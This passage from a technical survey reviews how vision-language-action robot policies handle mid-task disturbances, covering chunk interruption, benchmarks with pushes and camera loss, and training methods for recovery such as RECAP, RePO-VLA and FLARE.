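In Kinetix with delays, success was 35 percentage points higher with the correction than with plain switching, and 23 points higher than with real-time chunking. The researchers also tested the correction in LIBERO Spatial, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, using a 450-million-parameter VLA and a 32-million-parameter correction network. With 40 actions per chunk and a delay of 10 steps, success rose from 64.4% to 84.2%.

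More recent observations probably explain only part of the improvement. With 10 actions per chunk and no delay, the correction still added 7.4 points, so the second network seems to improve the actions in general. It is trained only on successful demonstrations. It can adjust a grasp when the cup has moved by a centimetre, but its training includes no examples of switching from carrying a cup to searching for it on the floor.

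#### Cutting a chunk short

A robot could also execute long chunks and drop the rest of a chunk when something unexpected happens. Sutton and colleagues' rule for interrupting options requires value estimates, which a cloned policy lacks. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a monitor that checks whether the scene is changing as expected.

The monitor is a network of 40 million parameters, trained on demonstrations to predict how an action will change the visual features that the VLA extracts from its camera images. While the robot moves, the program compares the predicted change $\Delta Z^{\text{exp}}$ with the actual one $\Delta Z^{\text{real}}$:

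$$E_t = 1 - \cos(\Delta Z^{\text{exp}}, \Delta Z^{\text{real}}).$$

The score is 0 when the features change in the predicted direction and 1 when the predicted and actual changes are unrelated. If the score stays well above its recent median for several steps in a row, the program discards the remaining actions and calls the policy again. Requiring several steps prevents a single bad image from triggering a stop, but slightly delays the response.

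Calling the policy again may not help, because it can produce nearly the same actions and leave the robot stuck. For that call only, the program therefore steers the new chunk towards actions that should undo the deviation, according to the monitor's predictions.

Pan and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated episodes per method on the RoboTwin benchmark. With 50 actions per chunk, the monitor raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 65.4% to 73.1%. Carrying out 30 actions per chunk without a monitor used about the same computing time and reached 69.4%, so observing the scene more often was enough to get about half the gain. On MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, the monitor raised success by 16 points for $\pi_{0.5}$ but only 4 to 5 for two other models.

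### When shorter chunks make a policy worse

In the same paper, all three models succeeded more often with shorter fixed horizons. But a simulator usually pauses while the policy computes, so computing more often doesn't delay the robot.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, compared ways of running $\pi_{0.5}$ when objects move. They used two simulated benchmarks and three tasks on a real arm: placing a cylinder in a moving cup, grasping a rolling can, and picking a red cube off a conveyor belt. They varied the length of the predicted chunk and how many of its actions the robot carried out, and adapted several published methods to the same model.

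The best prediction length was about one second in both simulations. The best execution horizon depended on how long the policy had trained. On the conveyor, a policy trained for 1,000 steps did best when it executed 5 actions per chunk, with 71% success, and one trained for 5,000 steps did best at 15 actions, with 67%.

The longer-trained version barely moved at the start of each chunk. If the program requested a new chunk after five actions, the scene had hardly changed, so the policy predicted the same slow start again. A long chunk gets a robot past a hesitation only if the robot executes enough of it to reach the movement. In its successful trials, the longer-trained version needed 61 policy calls and 15 seconds when it executed 5 actions per chunk, compared with 12 calls and under 9 seconds when it executed 15.

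Short chunks also hurt performance when a robot pauses to compute, because it pauses more often and the object keeps moving during each pause. At 10 actions per chunk, policies that paused succeeded in 20% of conveyor trials, compared with 60% to 75% for methods that computed while the robot moved.

A shorter delay did not always improve results either. *FASTER* and real-time chunking did equally well on the conveyor, although in a separate timing test *FASTER* delivered its first action in about 0.1 seconds and real-time chunking took about 0.33. The best method, ABPolicy, represents each chunk as a smooth curve and fits its beginning to the robot's recent movements. On the faster belt, it succeeded in 13% of trials at 20 actions a second and in 93% at 30. At the higher rate, the robot finished each chunk sooner, so the cube had less time to move before the next observation.

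Li and colleagues ran only 15 to 20 trials per setting in most real-robot comparisons, and moved the can and the cup by hand, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. A belt also moves steadily, so keeping up with it is easier to learn from demonstrations than responding to a shove that the demonstrations don't include.

They also tested a method that lets the policy set its own execution horizon by sampling 20 possible chunks and replanning early if they differ. It never beat the best fixed horizon, partly because the sampling doubled the time to the first action. Differences between samples can also be a poor signal for replanning, since they are large when several actions are equally good but small when a confident policy is reaching for an object that is about to move away.

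*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports the opposite result for a related method, with higher average success than the fixed horizons it tested, in simulation and on real robots. The method uses how widely the network spreads its attention over the image and instruction to determine when to replan. It needs no extra samples and adds little delay, which may explain some of the difference. But the spread of attention also measures the policy's uncertainty at the moment of prediction, so it cannot reflect later events, such as someone taking the cup away two steps later. A monitor that keeps comparing new images with its predictions can detect such events.

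## Tests that disturb a robot mid-task (since 2024)

Most success rates for VLAs come from episodes in which nothing disturbs the robot. The usual source is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023. A developer trains a policy on demonstrations of these tasks, runs it from similar starting scenes and counts the successes. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of the episodes, so the scores barely distinguish them, and they don't measure how well a model handles interruptions.

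Early tests altered the scene before the robot started, as in THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay and colleagues, 2024). *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cameras in such benchmarks keep delivering images, however much the scene has changed. Later, harder tests inject an event while the robot is working, such as a push or the loss of a camera.

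### Scenes altered before the start

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO's scenes in seven ways: it moved the third-person (external) camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, changed the background, added image noise, and moved or added objects. The table gives success rates for two of the ten models it tested and for two newer ones, ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026) and the model from *ΔWAM* (2026).

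| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different arm pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 94% | 16% | 7% | 61% | 79% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 82% | 92% |
| ABot-M0 | 97% | 66% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| ΔWAM | 98% | 61% | 96% | 91% | 94% |

$\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, failed almost every time when the arm started in a different pose. The newer models do much better, but moving the camera still lowers their scores by more than 30 points.

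ΔWAM is a world action model, a policy that predicts future video as well as actions. *ΔWAM* compares it with ordinary VLAs and other models that predict the future. The model beat the best competitor by 6.5 points when the arm started in a different pose but trailed the best by 14.9 points when the camera moved, so predicting video gave no general advantage in these tests. Another model, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), performed no worse when the instruction was reworded but succeeded in only 9.8% of episodes with a moved camera.

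Some of the apparent robustness seems to come from models ignoring their instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, and on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks it did about as well with no instructions at all. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. Several models also ignored added objects but did much worse when the target was in a different place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the targets usually are. Such models may fail when a target moves mid-task.

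Still, a changed start only roughly approximates an interruption. A robot that starts in an odd pose has an empty gripper and the whole episode ahead of it, whereas one that someone knocks halfway through a task may be holding a cup and still have part of an outdated action chunk to carry out.

### Blurred images and pushes during a task

In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of a disruption matters by blurring or fogging the images from both cameras in ten long LIBERO tasks. SmolVLA, a small open model, succeeded in 71.5% of episodes with normal images, 43.9% when the images deteriorated 30 to 70% of the way through a normal run and stayed bad, and 32.5% when they were bad from the start. The success rate of GR00T N1.7, a newer model from Nvidia, fell from 81.5% to 58.7% when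 the images deteriorated partway through.

In another test, the images cleared up after eight policy calls. SmolVLA then succeeded in 57.2% of episodes, 14 percentage points below its normal rate. The likely reason is that the arm had already moved somewhere unfamiliar or knocked something over.

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy, SALT, that uses the unexecuted part of an action chunk. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and carries out eight, leaving 42. If the images suddenly change, the leftover actions still reflect a plan made from a clear view. SALT briefly retrains the policy to produce nearly the same actions from the blurred image, then uses it to predict a new chunk. It repeats this at later policy calls, using the adapted policy's own leftover actions. Average success rose from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7. But each update takes SmolVLA about 560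 milliseconds instead of 135, and the robot waits.

On a real SO-101, an inexpensive tabletop arm, the researchers also switched off the room lights or put a mesh over the overhead camera. Across three tasks and four kinds of disruption, SmolVLA alone completed 21 of 240 attempts, and SmolVLA with SALT completed 47. With normal images, it completed 30 of 60.

When the images were bad from the start, SALT made almost no difference (32.9% against 32.5%), because the robot never had a plan made from a clear view. A benchmark that altered only the starting scene would have shown almost no benefit from the method. However, these tests do not move the objects. If the cup moved just as the camera blurred, the old plan would steer the arm to the wrong place.

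#### Training against noise does little for pushes

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests $\pi_0$ and other models on LIBERO under 17 kinds of interference with images, instructions, actions and the surroundings, including some that change the robot's actual movement. The closest to a shove is an external force of 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram sack. It lasts three to seven time steps and recurs every 40 to 50 steps. Under these pushes, the success rate of $\pi_0$ fell from 96.0% to 37.1%.

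They then trained $\pi_0$ to withstand interference. They corrupted the images and instructions but kept the demonstrator's action as the correct answer, mostly using whichever kind of corruption raised the policy's error most at that point in training. They also searched for the small change to the demonstrated action that the policy fit worst, and trained on that as well.

The benefit varied widely by disturbance. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels scattered over the image, from 23.0% to 42.3% with a constant error in every action, and only from 37.1% to 40.8% with pushes. The gain for pushes was small partly because the training did not include them, and probably also because a push moves the arm to a place where the demonstrator's action is no longer right, whereas dead pixels do not change what the arm should do.

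In real-robot tests with 25 demonstrations per task, the retrained policy's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. These tests covered noise, odd lighting and garbled instructions. Guo and colleagues left out pushes because they could damage the arm, so the gain is not evidence of how well the policy handles them.

### Losing a camera partway through

Jiang and colleagues built MAIL-Bench to test what happens when a camera stops delivering images altogether. It uses 18 tasks in simulated kitchens, such as opening a drawer, sliding a dishwasher rack and moving an object from the counter to a cabinet. Each task has 50 fixed scenes, which makes 900 in total. A test runs as follows:

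1. The policy attempts the scene with all cameras working. If it fails, the scene drops out of the test.
2. If it succeeds, the program notes how long it took.
3. The program restores exactly the same starting state and random seed, and runs the policy again.
4. At 30, 45 or 60% of the noted time, the policy loses the wrist camera, both third-person cameras or all three. The program discards the rest of the current action chunk and calls the policy at once.
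5. The cameras stay off until the attempt ends.

Three kinds of loss at three moments give nine conditions. For each task, let $h$ be the share of the 50 scenes that the policy solves with all cameras, and let $m_1$ to $m_9$ be the shares of those solved scenes that it still solves under each condition. The score for the task is the plain average of these ten numbers,

$$S = \frac{h + m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_9}{10},$$

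and the overall score is the average over the 18 tasks. For example, $\pi_{0.5}$ solved 32 of the 50 dishwasher-rack scenes, so $h = 0.64$. After losing the wrist camera at 30%, it still solved half of those 32, so that condition contributes 0.50. Its score for the task is 0.52.

The next table shows the average share of successes that each policy kept in the five pick-and-place tasks. It includes versions with MINT, a remedy that Jiang and colleagues designed.

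| Policy | Wrist lost at 30% | Wrist lost at 60% | Third-person lost at 30% | Third-person lost at 60% | All lost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5.9% | 20.0% | 23.9% | 37.5% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with MINT | 2.7% | 34.2% | 57.4% | 71.3% | 2.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 16.3% | 34.1% | 16.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 with MINT | 42.3% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 5.3% |

When $\pi_{0.5}$ lost its wrist camera early, it solved about 11 of the 159 pick-and-place scenes it could normally solve. Losing both third-person cameras did less harm, which makes sense for grasping because the wrist camera has the closest view of the object. Tap-turning showed the same pattern. $\pi_{0.5}$ failed at all 30 scenes it could normally solve when it lost the wrist camera at the 30% point, but solved all 30 without the third-person cameras. The order was reversed for closing a fridge, where it kept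 70% of its successes without the wrist camera and 9% without the third-person cameras.

#### Separating missing-view training from extra training

MINT has two parts. The first trains the policy with some or all cameras missing in 40% of the examples. The program marks each missing camera and makes the policy ignore its image slot, so the policy never has to interpret a black picture.

The second part replaces a lost view with a predicted one. For the wrist camera, the program extends the motion between the last two images. For the third-person cameras, a video model generates new images from the planned actions. The same model predicts the wrist view, which the program can check against the real wrist camera. If a prediction fails its checks, the program stops using it for the rest of the attempt, and the policy continues with the remaining cameras.

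MINT raised GR00T's overall score from 24.6 to 46.2 out of 100. But it also gave the policy 30,000 more training steps, and a policy may improve with more training of any kind. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained another copy of GR00T for the same number of steps on the same data, with no cameras missing, and gave it the same predicted views. They also ran the MINT version without predicted views. These are the averages over all 18 tasks:

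| Version of GR00T N1.5 | All cameras working | Kept after wrist loss at 30% | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 16.5% | 24.6 |
| Ordinary extra training, predicted views | 53.2% | 29.4% | 35.1 |
| Missing-view training, no predicted views | 54.0% | 41.2% | 43.8 |
| Missing-view training, predicted views (MINT) | 54.4% | 45.7% | 46.2 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether cameras went missing during training, so missing-view training accounts for 11.1 points, with a 95% interval from 8.7 to 13.3. Predicted views add 2.4 points to a policy that already has missing-view training. The remaining improvement, almost half the total, appears even without missing-view training. The control cannot separate the effect of extra training from that of predicted views in this remainder, because no version had ordinary extra training without predicted views.

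Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with missing cameras may also improve performance when all cameras work, by making the policy less dependent on superficial cues. Their control experiment gives little support for this, because ordinary extra training improved that performance by nearly as much.

They ran the control only for GR00T, so it is unclear how much of $\pi_{0.5}$'s rise in overall score, from 25.7 to 34.9, comes from extra training alone. MINT also did not measurably help $\pi_{0.5}$ after an early wrist loss. Over all 18 tasks, the share of successes $\pi_{0.5}$ kept changed by −1.0 points (interval −6.8 to +4.4). The drop from 5.9% to 2.7% in pick-and-place is therefore weak evidence that MINT made $\pi_{0.5}$ worse.

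GR00T with MINT beat the original GR00T on a real AgiBot G2 robot whichever cameras were missing, with ten trials per task and condition. MAIL-Bench's official score covers only permanent camera losses. The software can also restore a camera or freeze its image, but Jiang and colleagues use these options only for diagnosis, so the benchmark does not measure how well a policy resumes when its view returns.

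### When the robot makes the mistake itself

A robot can end up in an unfamiliar state without anyone disturbing it. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on a real SO-101 arm, whose loose joints and imprecise motors cause many errors. The tasks were moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box, and putting a pen in a holder. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and then ran it 20 times on each task, for a total of 320 episodes.

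Yu and Qiu describe four types of failure. In grasp instability, the gripper misses the object or drops it. In precision misalignment, the pen reaches the holder but does not fit in. The other two show more about how learned policies respond when something goes wrong.

In a repetition loop, the robot repeats a movement without getting closer to finishing. Such loops occurred in more than 90% of each policy's failed attempts. Trying again is sensible after a missed grasp, but a policy without memory may repeat the attempt that failed.

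In a state mismatch, the robot acts as though an earlier step had worked. For example, it misses the pen but still moves its empty gripper to the other side and opens it. This fault occurred in 98% of failed attempts by ACT, which has no pretraining on images and language, and in 46% of those by $\pi_{0.5}$. The paper states that each failed trial has one main failure type, but its counts overlap heavily. Of ACT's 53 failures, 50 involved a bad grasp, 49 a loop and 52 a mismatch. The counts therefore show which faults occurred together, but not which one caused an attempt to fail.

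The study also counts how often a policy got back on track without help:

| Policy | Successful attempts | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 45 of 80 | 8 of 26 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 1 of 31 | 3.2% |

These rates are based on very few events. If the events were independent, a standard 95% interval would run from about 17% to 50% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 11% to 36% for Wall-X, so the study does not establish which of them recovers better. SmolVLA recovered only once. Most of the successes also come from one task, packing snacks, which accounts for six of the eight recoveries by $\pi_{0.5}$ and five of the eight by Wall-X. Neither model recovered when sorting blocks.

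The denominator is also unclear. Yu and Qiu define it as all failure events, but the table lists only 31 opportunities to recover for ACT, which failed 53 attempts. Some failures must therefore not have counted as opportunities, and counting them differently could change the rates considerably.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Two of these studies ran SmolVLA on an SO-101 arm. In one, the model recovered from 3.2% of its own errors. In the other, it completed 21 of 240 attempts (about 9%) with impaired images. The percentages don't show which problem is harder for the model, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of attempts.

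Suppose the cup arm makes 100 attempts and would complete 80 of them if left alone. Somebody nudges the cup in all 100. In 40 attempts the gripper still catches it, and the arm finishes 32 of those. In the other 60 it misses, but in 12 of them it finds the cup again and finishes. Suppose also that all 44 completed attempts are among the 80 it would have completed anyway. The same robot then gets four different results:

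| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts among all disturbed ones | 44 / 100 | 44% |
| Successes kept, as in MAIL-Bench | 44 / 80 | 55% |
| Recoveries after a missed grasp, close to the measure of Yu and Qiu | 12 / 60 | 20% |
| Drop in success, as in LIBERO-Plus | 80 − 44 | 36 points |

*HELM* (2026) uses the first of these measures and calls it a recovery rate, although it includes attempts that the disturbance did not harm. The second measure removes the effect of general competence but scores each policy on a different set of scenes. In MAIL-Bench, for example, $\pi_{0.5}$ faced camera losses in 362 scenes and GR00T in 405. A drop in percentage points can also mislead, because a policy that starts at 30% cannot drop by 36 points.

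A common test would have to use the same events. *HELM* moves an object by up to 5 centimetres along each axis or flips the gripper between open and closed. Shin and colleagues move objects by 1 to 6 centimetres, tip them over, or displace the gripper by 4 to 10 centimetres. They keep everything within reach. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* likewise represents a drop by placing the object where the robot can pick it up, without simulating the fall. A high score on such tests doesn't show how a robot would handle an object that rolls out of reach.

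Researchers also have to check that a disturbance had an effect. LIBERO-Disturb, the benchmark in *DiMuRe*, records separately whether the program applied a disturbance, whether it had a physical effect, and whether the robot finished the task. Without the record of physical effect, a policy would get credit for handling a bump that never touched its target.

The timing of disturbances needs the same care. Guo and colleagues push the robot every 40 to 50 steps, so a slow policy gets more pushes per task than a fast one. MAIL-Bench avoids this by timing disturbances according to each policy's own completion time. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) offers a good model for testing collisions on a real robot. The program records each random jolt to the arm and repeats it exactly for the policy under comparison. The tests also balance early, middle and late events. Other conditions in the same work change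 the instruction, which calls for a different kind of response.

Time limits restrict how many times a robot can retry. *ForkCast* (2026), which tests slips and blocked views, ends each attempt after 240 control steps, while MAIL-Bench allows 450 to 1,050. Results vary between laboratories even with the same limits. GR00T N1.5 solved 45.0% of MAIL-Bench's scenes with all cameras working, but the public leaderboard for the same tasks lists it at 50.7%.

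A common test would also need a rule on what policies may practise beforehand. MINT's training permanently removes cameras at random points between 30 and 70% of the way through an episode, and its test removes them at 30, 45 and 60%. Guo and colleagues trained their policy without the pushes used in its test. MINT's result therefore measures how well a policy handles an interruption it was trained for, while Guo and colleagues' result measures how well a policy handles one that was absent from training.

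## Teaching recovery by correction and practice (since 2024)

Demonstrations contain few recoveries, partly because the people recording them avoid mistakes and partly because developers often discard attempts that go wrong. Software that generates new demonstrations from recorded ones does not fix this shortage. MimicGen, for example, cuts recorded attempts into pieces and adapts them to new object positions, but *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that pieces of successful attempts contain no recoveries.

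Such recordings also tie the arm's pose to the stage of the task, because the arm is always holding a cup when it is above the rack. A policy can therefore learn to infer its progress from the arm's pose and open the gripper above the rack even if the arm never grasped the cup. The state mismatches that Yu and Qiu counted on a real arm fit this explanation.

Keeping failed attempts in the training data can make a policy worse, because behavioural cloning copies the mistake along with the repair. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RePO-VLA* with two robot arms folding a towel. A policy trained only on successes folded it in 4 of 10 attempts. Adding complete recordings of failures and recoveries reduced that to 0, while adding only the corrective part of each recording left it at 4. A robot learning from its failures therefore needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones within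 the same recording.

### Labelling actions by their effect on progress

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence use predictions of how long a task will still take. Their method is RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They used it to train a VLA named $\pi^*_{0.6}$, which also gives their paper its title. It works as follows:

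1. A value network trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations to predict the remaining time. Each step costs 1 and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so a value of −100 means about 100 steps to go.
2. A program compares the network's predictions before and after each action. If the action brought enough progress, it gets a positive label, and otherwise a negative one.
3. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input.
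4. The developers fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, so that it is good enough to practise.
5. The robot attempts the task with the label set to positive, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator also watches and takes over to correct mistakes. The program gives these corrections a positive label.
6. Both networks train again on all the data for the task, and the robot returns to step 5. Each time, training restarts from the general versions of the networks, which keeps them from drifting over several rounds.

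The quantity behind the label is the advantage,

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V$ is the predicted value and $r_k$ is −1 for each step in between. Suppose the cup arm has about 100 steps to go. It carries out 50 actions, after which the network predicts 30 more. The advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, so the arm is 20 steps ahead of expectation. If the cup slips during those 50 actions and the prediction rises to 180, the advantage is $-50 - 180 + 100 = -130$. In the next 50 actions the arm might grasp the cup again and bring the prediction down to 90, for an advantage of $-50 - 90 + 180 = 40$. The same recording now supplies a bad example and a good one, and nobody had to mark where the mistake ended. In a real laundry recording, the network's values dropped when the left arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt.

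A second calculation shows why the label changes what the robot does. Suppose that after a slip the policy grasps the cup again in 20% of cases and carries on with an empty gripper in 80%. Suppose also that 90% of the new grasps get a positive label, but only 10% of the empty carries. Among the positive examples, the share of new grasps is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%.$$

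A policy that always receives the positive label should therefore grasp again about 69% of the time. But if the policy had never grasped again during practice, training would have no such examples to favour. The operator's corrections provide them, much as the expert's answers do in DAgger. The value network is needed only during training, so the method adds no inference delay.

#### What practice achieved

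Amin and colleagues tested $\pi^*_{0.6}$ on a two-armed robot that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. They compared it with an earlier version of the model, fine-tuned on demonstrations but without practice. For espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

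The robots practiced relatively little by the standards of reinforcement learning. For T-shirts, four robots made 300 attempts per round without corrections, and two rounds raised throughput by 50%. For boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator standing by. Box throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

Practice could also remove a specific fault. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the policy often folded it wrongly before practice, and counted a fold as correct only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

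The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are long runs for a learned policy, but their duration does not show how many drinks went wrong. Clothes differed and sheets of cardboard stuck together, but nobody shoved the arms or pulled a shirt away. The gains therefore show that the robot got better at avoiding and repairing its own mistakes under ordinary variation. The tests also took place in the setting where the robot had practiced, and people still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

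RECAP could wrongly train the policy to avoid places where people often stop the arm. Like Sarsa, its value network learns from what actually happened, including the interruptions.

### Practising after deliberate disturbances

Liufu and colleagues deliberately cause failures and record the recoveries. In simulation, a program disturbs the grasp and a planner with access to the full state of the scene corrects it. On real arms, operators steer the robot into a bad state and then back out.

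Training has two stages. The first uses ordinary demonstrations and only the corrective part of each recovery, stored as a separate episode. Liufu and colleagues argue that this prevents the policy from treating the earlier mistake as the cue for the correction. But their policy receives only the current observation, so the benefit may instead come from no longer copying the mistake.

The second stage brings back the complete recordings and gives the policy an extra input between 0 and 1 at each step. Successful and corrective actions get 1, and actions that led to the mistake get 0. For attempts that failed without a repair, the number is

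$$v_t = V\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3,$$

where $T$ is the length of the attempt and $V$ measures how closely it resembles successful ones. If $V = 0.8$, a step one-tenth of the way through gets 0.58 and a step halfway through gets 0.10. The policy can thus learn a good approach from an attempt that ended badly. When the robot runs, this input is always 1, and no monitor has to detect a failure.

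#### Holding the gripper open

The RePO-VLA paper also introduced FRBench, a benchmark that disturbs a robot at a critical moment and measures whether it can still finish the task. In the main simulated test, FRBench holds the gripper open for 30 frames, about one second, just as the robot tries to grasp. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 15.0% of these attempts in standard scenes and 15.4% in randomised ones, while the full RePO-VLA method completed 37.0% and 43.0%.

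The researchers trained the baselines only on undisturbed successes, after removing every failure and recovery from the data. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of having recovery data and of the method for using it.

Two of the ten tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, account for most of the score of the baseline, $\pi_{0.5}$, in standard scenes. On the other eight, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in an average of 3.5% of disturbed attempts and RePO-VLA in 25%, which is a large improvement but still a low success rate. The paper reports 50 attempts per task, but all twenty of RePO-VLA's scores are multiples of 10%, as they would be with only ten attempts each.

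#### Disturbing real arms

In the tests on real arms, a person disturbed each attempt once by moving an object, forcing a slip or obstructing the arms. The type of disturbance and the stage of the task were set in advance, and the person did not know which policy was running. The table shows averages for pouring water and folding a towel, with each percentage based on 20 attempts. It includes a policy trained with an open-source reproduction of RECAP's labelling method, using a fixed set of recordings and no repeated practice.

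| Training | Extra recordings per task | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, successes only | 0 | 35% | 20% |
| RePO-VLA, first stage | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| RePO-VLA, both stages | 50 | 40% | 30% |
| RePO-VLA, both stages | 100 | 70% | 65% |
| RePO-VLA, both stages | 200 | 80% | 75% |
| RECAP labelling | 50 | 55% | 30% |
| RECAP labelling | 100 | 75% | 60% |

The rise from 20% to 75% was an increase from 4 to 15 successes in 20 attempts, and it used four times the usual 50 recordings of recovery data. With 50 recordings, the policy performed worse after the second stage than after the first stage alone. Across all four real tasks, the full method with 50 recordings raised success under disturbance only from 20% to 30%.

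The policy needed the labels as well as the extra data. On the towel task, it completed 7 of 10 disturbed attempts when trained with the labels, but only 2 of 10 when trained on the same enlarged dataset without them. The labels give only loose control over the policy. In a separate towel test, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with the label input set to 0, compared with 22 with the input set to 1.

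RECAP's labelling did about as well as RePO-VLA with 100 recordings, succeeding in 12 disturbed attempts compared with 13. RECAP's recordings came from the robot's own attempts and contained fewer severe failures. This is some evidence that practice under ordinary conditions also helps with disturbances, although 20 attempts are too few to show which method is better.

### Making more out of a few recoveries

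Recording two hundred recoveries per task is a lot of work for an operator. *FLARE* reduces this work by generating most of its recovery data from a handful of recordings. It divides failures into those where only the arm is in an unusual position and those where the scene itself needs repair.

For the first kind, a program creates "retry" data. It uses MimicGen to turn 10 human demonstrations into 500 for each task, then breaks each one into steps such as grasping and placing. Between steps, the program moves the arm at random by up to half a metre and turns the hand by up to 45 degrees, then calculates a smooth path back to where the next step begins. The policy trains on the return path and the step that follows, but not on the random movement. The training data therefore shows the same scene with the arm in many different poses, which weakens the false link between pose and progress.

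Zhao and colleagues use "reset" skills, each of which puts one object back into a usable state, for failures that moving the arm back does not fix, such as a toppled cup. They first run the policy for hundreds of episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that can analyse video, then identifies the object to repair and the moment of failure. People record 20 repairs per skill, starting from these failed states, and a program expands them to 500. If two objects are stuck together, the program moves both to a new place without changing their relative position, so the new example still contains the same problem.

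During a task, a monitor decides when to switch from the main policy to a reset skill and back. Over nine simulated tasks, average success rose from 72.2% for $\pi_{0.5}$ to 84.0%. Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts separately on two versions each of a coffee-machine task and a three-piece assembly task, with these averages:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 60.5% |
| Reset skills only | 65.5% |
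| Retry data only | 70.0% |
| Both | 73.5% |
| Both, with a person choosing the reset skill | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the retry data. Reset skills added only 3.5 points, partly because the monitor made mistakes and partly because some skills were poor. The robot could reset the coffee machine's lid in 84% of attempts, but a coffee pod in only 24%. To stand a toppled pod upright, the robot has to turn it, which is hard with a simple gripper. The program also generated few usable examples of this difficult repair.

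On a real arm, success rose from 25 to 30 out of 40 attempts at stacking three blocks, and from 18 to 22 out of 40 at inserting a U-shaped block. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The real-robot training sets were also smaller, with 10 recordings expanded to 50 for each task or skill. The tests included the robot's own errors but no deliberate disturbances. The supplement to *FLARE* excludes failures that the designers considered unrecoverable, such as an object on the floor or a toppled coffee machine too large for the gripper to turn.

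### Recovery learned by trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning can find a repair that nobody has demonstrated, provided that a simulator can reproduce the failure. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, use it to train a set of small correction policies on top of an unchanged VLA. During a recovery, the robot carries out the sum of two actions,

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{VLA}} + a_t^{\text{correction}}.$$

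According to the *ReCoVLA* project page, the correction moves only the Fetch robot's base and torso. It can bring the robot to a position from which the VLA can continue.

Before training, a model that understands images classifies simulated failures, such as a can lying on the table or a toolbox lid left open, and selects the applicable parts of a prepared reward. A fixed program then switches these parts on in a sensible order. For example, the robot gets no reward for moving towards the bin until it has grasped the can. Otherwise, it could earn reward by moving an empty gripper to the bin.

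Over three simulated tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 36.7% of attempts without corrections. Corrections trained with all the selected rewards active at once raised this to 48.3%, and activating the rewards in order raised it to 66.7%. On the real robot, success rose from 27% to 61.7% without further training. A correction trained on a single reward for the whole task brought no average improvement on the real robot.

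Each average comes from 60 attempts, 20 per task. The corrections also helped with new objects, such as a taller can, raising the success rate from 10.0% for the VLA alone to 53.3%. New types of failure are a harder test than new objects, because the VLA carries on without correction if the simulator has not reproduced that type of failure.

*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) combines learning with conventional controllers. Engineers write controllers for the normal steps, such as picking up a box and placing it on a shelf. When a force sensor detects a collision, a learned policy takes over. Each time it acts, the policy can move the gripper by 2 centimetres, turn it by 90 degrees, or hand control back to one of the engineered controllers. It receives a reward only if the task then succeeds, so it learns both how to recover and where to rejoin the task. The engineered controllers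 serve as ready-made options, in the sense used by Sutton and colleagues.

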